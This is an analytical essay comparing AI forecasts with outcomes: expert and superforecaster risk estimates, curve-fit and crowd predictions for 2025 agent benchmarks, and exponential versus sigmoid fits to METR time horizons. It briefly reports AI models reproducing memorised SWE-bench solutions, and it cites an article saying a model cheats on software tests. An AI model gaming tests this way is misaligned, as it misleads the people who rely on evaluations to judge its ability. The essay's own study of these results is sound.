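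The institute hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would help show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. On long-term questions, the median expert gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% for domain experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

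The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These scores therefore don't justify dismissing the experts' higher estimates as the work of poor forecasters. The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress also doesn't show that their estimates of AI risk were too low.

The finding is weaker evidence that short-run skill is unrelated to judgement about the long run. Accuracy on 38 questions, some with shared causes, is only a rough measure of a person's ability. If a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, that is at the edge of statistical significance, so the tournament could easily have missed it.

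The estimates of risk may be unreliable too. In the institute's survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested this. Random errors in the risk estimates would also push the measured correlations towards zero.

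Many of the short-run questions also had little to do with the disagreement about risk. On 45 shorter-run indicators, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show which side is right about 2100. The superforecasters' estimates of risk stayed low even when the institute asked them to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to only 1%, so their low estimates did not depend mainly on doubts that AGI would arrive.

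A follow-up project looked for near-term questions that would matter more. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at about 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and proposed events by 2030 that would change their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that even the best of these questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

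Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, particularly on questions too far in the future for anyone to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that people strongly concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The institute also found that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. But people often assume that others think as they do, which gives anyone with a common opinion an advantage in predicting others' forecasts, so this finding is not independent evidence that the risks are low.

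More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1% and the domain experts' was 9%, but only five domain experts answered.

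## A statistical model and a crowd forecast the same benchmarks for 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute compared people with simple algorithms, but it pooled its AI questions with those on climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Two sets of forecasts from the winter of 2024–25 allow a more direct comparison. Both predicted scores on the same three benchmarks for the turn of 2026, one using a curve fitted to past scores and the other using the answers of 421 survey respondents.

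The three benchmarks test AI agents, which work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix 500 real problems from open-source Python software. Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional-level hacking contests. RE-Bench, built by the research organisation METR, contains seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, so an agent that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

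### Six ways to extend the trend

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Each starts from either an AI model's release date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. In the two one-step methods, that input, x, determines the score directly:

score = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The function σ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the analyst chooses a and b to fit the data. The four two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability, z, then convert it into a score:

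z = cx + d

score = σ(gz + h)

One choice for z is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between AI models. Earlier researchers found that it accounts for about 80% of that variation. The other choice is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two AI models' answers they prefer.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(gcx + gd + h), so both kinds of method fit a logistic curve against time when the input is release date. The middle step changes which data determine the slope. Few AI models had been tested on the agent benchmarks, but almost all the leading models had an Elo rating.

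All six methods are descriptive extrapolations. Pimpale and colleagues see "no inherent reason" why a release date should affect performance, and use the date as a stand-in for better algorithms and growing computing power. A forecast based on dates would have stayed the same even if chip supplies had collapsed in 2025.

### A backtest on 38 language models

To choose between the methods, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 AI models with scores on six older benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for record-setting models. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

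| | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The statistical forecast uses the second-best method, which predicts an AI model's Elo rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating. The best method requires every AI model to have been tested on the same set of benchmarks, and developers of leading models no longer publish how much computing power they use.

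As with backtests generally, the designers of this one could already see the answers. It also provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and each contained few record-setting models. Elo was part of both the second-best method and the worst, which suggests that chance affected the ranking. Some of the scores were also unreliable. On the hardest MATH problems, the leaderboard recorded 38% for Qwen2-72B and 1% for its successor, which had a much higher Elo rating. A grading fault seems more likely than such a large loss of ability.

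### The curve's forecasts and the results

A score depends on both the AI model and elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best out of the model with tools, prompts and extra computing. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 AI models through a deliberately simple program that let them run commands and edit files, with a limit of 50 messages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this program and 62.2% with the best public program built around it.

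They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast used only the simple program's results, while the state-of-the-art forecast added the best public scores. For RE-Bench they had just eight scores from METR, all with little elicitation. The results are those Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025.

| | Low-elicitation forecast | State-of-the-art forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
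|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The state-of-the-art forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. Together these give a typical error of about 12 points, not much worse than the 9.5 in the backtest, even though the forecasts looked much further ahead. (The paper also gives 85% in one place for SWE-bench Verified, which would reduce that miss to 4 points.)

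Record scores can't show whether the low-elicitation forecasts were right. A fair test would run the same simple program, with the same limits, on the AI models of January 2026. Even simple programs can produce very different scores. When Epoch AI upgraded the program, test environments and token limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation in February 2026, the scores of the AI models it retested rose significantly.

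The gap in points between forecast and result is a poor measure of how early or late progress was, because a logistic curve flattens near the top. On such a curve, ln(s / (1 − s)) rises by the same amount every month, where s is the score as a share of the maximum. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026, which gives the monthly rate for each. SWE-bench Verified ended 2025 about four months behind the forecast and Cybench about six months ahead. On RE-Bench, where they assumed a maximum of 1.67 and expected a score of 1 around December 2026, the result was about 17 months ahead. These figures are rough because they estimated the dates and the scores by slightly different procedures.

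The 95% interval for reaching 1 on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The forecast was therefore compatible with a score above 1 by the end of 2025, but it would also have been compatible with no such score for another seven years.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because most of the AI models in their data had improved mainly through more and better initial training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, began a shift to models that use much more computing power to reason before answering. Progress on Cybench and RE-Bench did exceed the forecasts, but the scores alone don't show that reasoning was the cause. The RE-Bench result also combined newer models with more elicitation than the forecast assumed.

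### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, ran its survey with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, so some respondents may have seen those forecasts before giving their own.

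The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI specialists. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad.

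Besides the three agent benchmarks, the survey covered OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) and FrontierMath (several hundred very hard mathematics problems). It also asked about the combined revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The table gives Epoch AI's figures.

| | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
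|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

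OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, during the survey, which is why two benchmarks have two starting values.

On benchmarks, this crowd did far better than the Hypermind forecasters did on MATH and MMLU in 2022. A forecast of no change would have missed by 47 points on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld, while the crowd missed by 20 and 13. Its errors went in both directions, so they show no sign of a general bias towards slow or fast progress.

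Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmarks averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, on Epoch's scale, where higher was better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

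People with later median dates for high-level machine intelligence forecast the benchmarks as well as people with a median date of 2030. This weakens an inference in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which suggests that, taken naively, accurate benchmark forecasts from the 2030 group mean the world is roughly on track for that date. Some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think high-level machine intelligence is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it.

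### Curve and crowd side by side

| | Curve | Crowd median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve was slightly closer on the first two benchmarks, and the crowd was much closer on the third. Across SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the curve missed by an average of 11 points and the crowd by 13.6. Two questions are too few to show that a difference of less than three points reflects skill.

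The RE-Bench comparison is unfair because the survey and the curve used different kinds of score. The survey counted any system that worked within realistic constraints, whatever tools and elicitation it used. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* sets out these rules for a matching question. The respondents started from a score of 0.61, which came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 attempts at each problem and keeping the best. Pimpale and colleagues had a score of 0.51 for the same AI model. A curve fitted to scores like theirs should give a lower forecast, even if it describes progress equally well.

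The two forecasts also used different information. The paper came out in February 2025, after the survey had closed, but the newest AI model in its main dataset was o1. Two-thirds of the respondents answered after OpenAI had announced o3, so they knew about a large jump in performance that the paper's curve did not include.

Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. If the respondents had added ten percentage points to their forecasts, the median would have been 72%, halving the error. The main dataset used for the curve also had no Cybench score for o1.

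Three or four people answered each of the survey's questions on Metaculus in the month the paper appeared. Their median forecasts were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench and 1.01 for RE-Bench. So few forecasts are weak evidence about Metaculus as a whole, but the Cybench forecast was again about 20 points too low.

The statistical model and the crowd made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, perhaps because many respondents also extended past trends. The crowd had a clearer advantage on questions with almost no past data to fit. FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%, and a line through those two points would have been useless for forecasting the following year.

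### How o3 moved the forecasts

The crowd's forecast for FrontierMath missed by less than one point, partly because it combined answers given before and after o3 was announced. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Those errors imply medians of roughly 10% and 50%, and combining the two groups produced 40%. If the survey had closed before the announcement, it would have been another large underestimate of progress in mathematics.

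Forecasts for RE-Bench also rose after OpenAI announced o3, although the company had not reported a RE-Bench score for the model. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him answered when o3's results were already public. The overall ranking therefore reflects both forecasting skill and the advantage of answering later.

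The reported o3 scores were not directly comparable with the scores that later decided the forecasting questions. The reported 24% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. The final score of 40.7% also came from Epoch's tests. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had its problems and solutions, except for 50 held-back questions.

On SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues rejected o3's score of 71.7% because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. Their rules allowed only one attempt, since a working programmer can't check several answers against the hidden tests and submit the best. By their count, the record at the end of December 2024 was 62%. A respondent who started from 71.7% could easily forecast too high a score.

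### What the respondents' reasons show

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI identifies two likely causes of the error on Cybench. Some people called the tasks hard without extending the trend in scores. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability might bring scrutiny. Someone could make this second argument and still expect hacking ability to improve rapidly.

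On SWE-bench Verified, respondents with high forecasts argued that reasoning models suited programming tasks and that companies were working specifically to raise their scores. They also expected scores to follow an S-curve and thought the steep part had begun. Epoch thinks these arguments were broadly right and calls it "slightly puzzling" that the score did not get closer to 90%. Some people with lower forecasts were still using the 55% record, because the organisers did not update the reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened.

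Respondents who expected rapid progress on OSWorld saw it as an engineering problem that more staff and effort would solve. The doubters thought it required an understanding of images that AI models lacked. Epoch considers this argument overstated because an agent can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface, though few people knew this at the time.

The median RE-Bench forecast was nearly perfect, but the reasoning behind the individual forecasts was weaker than that accuracy suggests. Several people who forecast scores below 0.9 called their answer a naive guess or gave little reasoning. Those in the middle of the range more often extrapolated from past progress, but they used different data and got different results. Some forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems, and Epoch suspects they had not considered this limit.

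Specialists also made mistakes. One Epoch researcher wrote in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50%, and thought even 75% reasonable. Epoch had labeled a quarter of the problems as undergraduate level and half as graduate level, so an AI model that could handle both should have approached 75%. But the labels did not match which problems were difficult for AI models, partly because the models could guess some answers from an informal argument. The researcher also blamed an overreaction to o3.

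### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

A year after the forecasts, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit that may partly explain why scores on that benchmark fell short. It covers 138 of the 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

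Some tests reject correct work because they require details that the problem description never mentions. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name, so a programmer who fixes the fault with a differently named function fails. Other tests check for extra work that the description leaves out, such as fixes to two more faults.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no system could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the record of 80.9%. To reach the crowd's forecast of 88%, a system would have had to solve all 418 remaining problems and 22 of the flawed ones.

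AI models could exceed that limit by reproducing solutions from their training data. All three models that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a feature the description did not ask for, apparently drawing on the software's release notes. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score rises to about 90%.

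Writing about the survey before the audit, Epoch estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors and doubted that these errors had held scores to about 80%. Across its runs of many AI models, at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. Both sets of figures suggest a ceiling below 90% for most systems, but neither shows that the limit was 80.9%.

A lower ceiling would have reduced the curve's forecast. If the curve passed through 62% in December 2024 and 87% in January 2026, it would have been at about 31% in December 2023. A logistic curve through the same 2023 and 2024 scores, but with a ceiling of 83.6%, gives about 79% for January 2026, two points below the result. This ceiling was estimated after the result was known, so the calculation is not evidence that Pimpale and colleagues could have done better, but it does show that much of their error could have come from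 assuming that 100% was attainable.

The audit also makes it harder to say what a correct forecast would have meant, because flawed tests lower scores and memorized solutions raise them. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

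Developers had also run different subsets of the test's 500 problems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for one of its models, because some problems would not run reliably on their computers. Epoch leaves out 16 for the same reason and estimates that this changes scores very little.

### A changing test and an incomplete one

OSWorld changed substantially between the time respondents forecast its scores and December 2025. A major update in July altered most of the tasks, and the maintainers later changed the instructions for another tenth. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites.

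Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3%, then raised it to 72.6%. The revision doubled the crowd's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also put the record just above, instead of below, the 72.4% that a group of computer science students scored on the original tasks, though the changes to the test weaken that comparison.

The RE-Bench question specified the original seven problems, but the reported score of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five. The crowd's median forecast of 1.1 was close to that score. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, in which case the crowd's forecast was too low for the best score that existing systems could have achieved.

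### Risk levels set by OpenAI

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its AI models could be without safeguards. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical.

| Area | Change in the question | Median probability | Epoch AI's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
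| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category |

The third resolution is open to dispute. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would resolve as ambiguous, because the new framework tracked these risks differently. Epoch still counted it as "yes", judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of giving useful help to people with only basic training.

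Whether the crowd did well depends on this ruling. With all three "yes" results, its average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Without the disputed question, it is 0.141. In their explanations, many respondents doubted that AI models could give novices much help, which supports Epoch's reading that they underestimated the risk. But the questions depended on how a company classified its own products, so respondents were partly forecasting company policy.

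### Revenue and public concern

The crowd greatly underestimated revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its median forecast for their combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, little more than half the $30.4 billion they reached.

Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue, which would give a lower figure for a growing company. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the questions, also pointed out that respondents who confused the two would still get an annualised answer if they multiplied the survey's annualised starting figure by an expected growth rate.

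The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median respondent forecast that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. That growth would have taken $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, about 4.8-fold in one year.

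Extrapolating even the survey's own background figures gives more than $16 billion. In those figures, OpenAI's revenue grew from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and at that rate it would have reached about $18 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic's grew from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and at that rate it would have reached $6 billion a year later. Together, the two trends give between $24 billion and $25 billion. But OpenAI's revenue had grown only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, so a respondent who extrapolated from the latest two figures would have forecast much less.

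Forecasting the companies separately also matters because the total grows faster as the faster-growing company makes up more of it. Epoch AI later estimated yearly growth of 3.4 times at OpenAI and 10 times at Anthropic. Many respondents had said they extrapolated growth of two to three times a year.

Other forecasters began with similar numbers and raised them during the year. In early February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a median of $15.7 billion from seven people, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. By mid-August, 13 people had a central estimate of $29.9 billion. That was very close to the final figure, but more than half of the year's growth may already have been visible by then.

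The revenue total is an imperfect measure. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its share of the payment, while Anthropic counts all of it. xAI bought the social network X during the year, so the organisers had to estimate how much of the combined company's revenue came from AI. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the $14 billion gap.

The crowd overestimated public concern about technology. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The median forecaster expected 2% to name computers or technology, but about 0.6% did, depending on which months are averaged. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses or fears about AI safety to raise the figure. Epoch suspects that others just picked a small round number.

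The respondents therefore expected AI to worry the public more and earn less money than it did. A general tendency to exaggerate AI's importance would explain only the first error. Epoch suggests that forecasters had less to extrapolate from because good data on AI's effects outside the laboratory were scarce.

### How well the intervals covered the results

About a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% interval.

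| | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Over the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the stated 80%. The Metaculus tournament did worse, since its ranges for benchmarks were much too narrow. However, the people who chose to give intervals here may have been more careful than those who did not.

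The table's 906 intervals are weaker evidence than 906 independent tests would be, because they cover only seven outcomes, and the five benchmark scores tend to rise together. All 149 intervals for RE-Bench, for example, were scored against one result, so if that result had been 0.8, a large share of them could have missed it. The low coverage on revenue still shows that more than two-fifths of the people who gave a range for it considered the actual figure unlikely.

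### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds questions about how much AI speeds up people's work. One question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Under the rules reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the organisers will use the latest official scores if Epoch changes its method or its set of benchmarks. If the scores' meaning has changed, the organisers may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

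In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, forecasters predict a rate of growth instead of a percentage score. The doubling time is how long it takes for the length of task that leading AI models can complete to double. This avoids the problem of a score reaching its ceiling, but forecasters still have to decide whether the doubling time will stay constant.

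## Exponential and S-shaped curves fitted to METR's time horizons

If METR's doubling time stays constant, time horizons will grow exponentially. Because a time horizon has no built-in maximum, it should show more clearly than a percentage score whether progress itself is slowing. METR and its critics have fitted both exponential and S-shaped curves to the same horizons, and results from newer AI models can now be used to test both.

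### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the time skilled people typically need for tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard the tasks are and doesn't depend on how long the model takes.

METR first needs to estimate how long each task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR does this for the 228 software tasks in its current suite. Usually about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid times this way and used an expert's estimate instead.

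METR then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a logistic regression to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's human time. The parameter α reflects the AI model's ability, and β is the drop in its log-odds of success each time the task length doubles. The chance of success is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so

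50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would complete about 60% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and about 40% of tasks twice as long as that horizon.

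### METR's doubling times

A separate regression gives the trend. METR takes the AI models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

ln h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is ln 2 / b, where b is the slope of the line fitted to the natural logarithms of the horizons. METR reported an R² of 0.98, which means the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. R² could still be this high if the trend had recently bent, because the horizons had grown from seconds to hours and the bend would be small compared with that total rise.

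METR's 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months. A revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, announced in January 2026, gave shorter doubling times (METR, 2026).

| AI models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, original suite | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| From 2019, revised suite | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
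| From 2024, revised suite | 89 days | 17-fold |

Most of the difference comes from the starting year, as it did with the price of solar modules. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 raises the estimated yearly growth from about sevenfold to seventeenfold, but the later fit uses only two years of data. METR had already noted in its original report that progress might have sped up.

The revision also changed the horizons. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed some tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to exploit. GPT-5's horizon rose by 56%, from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) to 3 hours 34 minutes on the revised one. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

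### A sigmoid that bends in June 2025

METR had considered an S-shaped curve and concluded that any slowdown was far off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagreed. They took 15 record-setting AI models from METR's data, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, another name for a logistic curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

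In this formula, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month peaks, came out as 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

They also fitted a more elaborate model with two components, because they suspected that two technologies had taken turns in driving progress:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the general ability an AI model gets from its initial training, and "reasoning" is the ability developers add by training it to work through problems step by step, as OpenAI did with o1. Each component follows its own curve over time, and the reasoning component applies only to models with that additional training.

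| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.4 | 5.2 |
| Two components, both sigmoids | 203.7 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18.4 |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 511.8 | 22.6 |
| Two components, both exponentials | 2,874.7 | 53.6 |

The sigmoid's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but all these errors are in-sample. The sigmoid also has three free parameters to the exponential's two.

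The choice of error measure also favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR chose its line to minimise squared errors in logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal percentage misses. In squared minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 20% adds 1,024 to the sum, but missing a 4-minute horizon by 20% adds only 0.64. The sigmoid's fit therefore depended almost entirely on the latest AI models. An exponential fitted in minutes would have had an error no larger than 339.9, and probably smaller.

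In the bottom row of the table, the model with two exponentials has more than eight times the error of METR's exponential because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to horizons in minutes. With γ₂ close to zero, the model turns into METR's exponential, so it could hardly have fitted worse than METR's if both had minimised the same error.

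Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the comparison is unfair because the loss functions differ, and that they had only enough data for an in-sample test. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show that existing forecasts of it are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### The ceiling implied by the sigmoid

Even without a formal forecast, the logistic curve implies a ceiling that later measurements can contradict. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls on 6 June 2025, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. Two record-setting AI models came out on either side of it, o3 in April with a horizon of 92 minutes and Grok 4 in July with a horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes for 6 June, and therefore a ceiling of about 3.4 hours. Using o3's horizon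 instead gives 3.1 hours, and using Grok 4's gives 3.7 hours.

| AI model | Date | 50% horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 h | at least 4.7 |

The figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

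Ge and colleagues' preprint of 9 February 2026 covers 15 AI models but not Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR had already published. That horizon was above the implied ceiling.

The change of suite makes the later comparisons less conclusive. If the revised suite raised every horizon by as much as it raised GPT-5's, the ceiling would be about 5.4 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so that result alone would not quite rule out the adjusted ceiling. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least three times that ceiling, which is much harder to reconcile with it.

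An S-shaped curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point could still fit all the horizons, but testing it would require new AI models.

The version with two sigmoids puts the inflection for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. It predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. Ge and colleagues report that this curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then, a horizon of one hour in February 2025, doubling every 207 days, would have reached roughly 5 hours. Mythos Preview had passed that level months earlier. These horizons were measured too early to test whether growth plateaus, but the plateau was predicted to start at too low a level.

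The component model offers an explanation of what drives progress, which neither METR's line nor the single sigmoid does. On a single sigmoid, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, reaching half its initial value at the inflection point, so doubling times should keep getting longer, but METR's have got shorter. The component model can produce a temporary acceleration when reasoning is introduced, and researchers could check its separate claims about base ability and reasoning.

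### The exponential's own test

METR's exponential also forecast Opus 4.6's time horizon inaccurately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised suite. Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so its forecast horizon for each doubling time is 60 minutes × 2^(346 / doubling time in days).

| Doubling time | When METR published it | Implied horizon for Opus 4.6 |
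|---|---|---|
| 207 days | March 2025 | 3.2 h |
| 131 days | January 2026 | 6.2 h |
| 89 days | January 2026 | 14.8 h |
| Measured | | about 12 h (5 to 66 h) |

METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* announced the original trend on 19 March 2025, almost 11 months before Opus 4.6 came out. The trend's prediction of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore an out-of-sample forecast, though METR did not register it as a question with resolution rules. The measured horizon was nearly four times as long.

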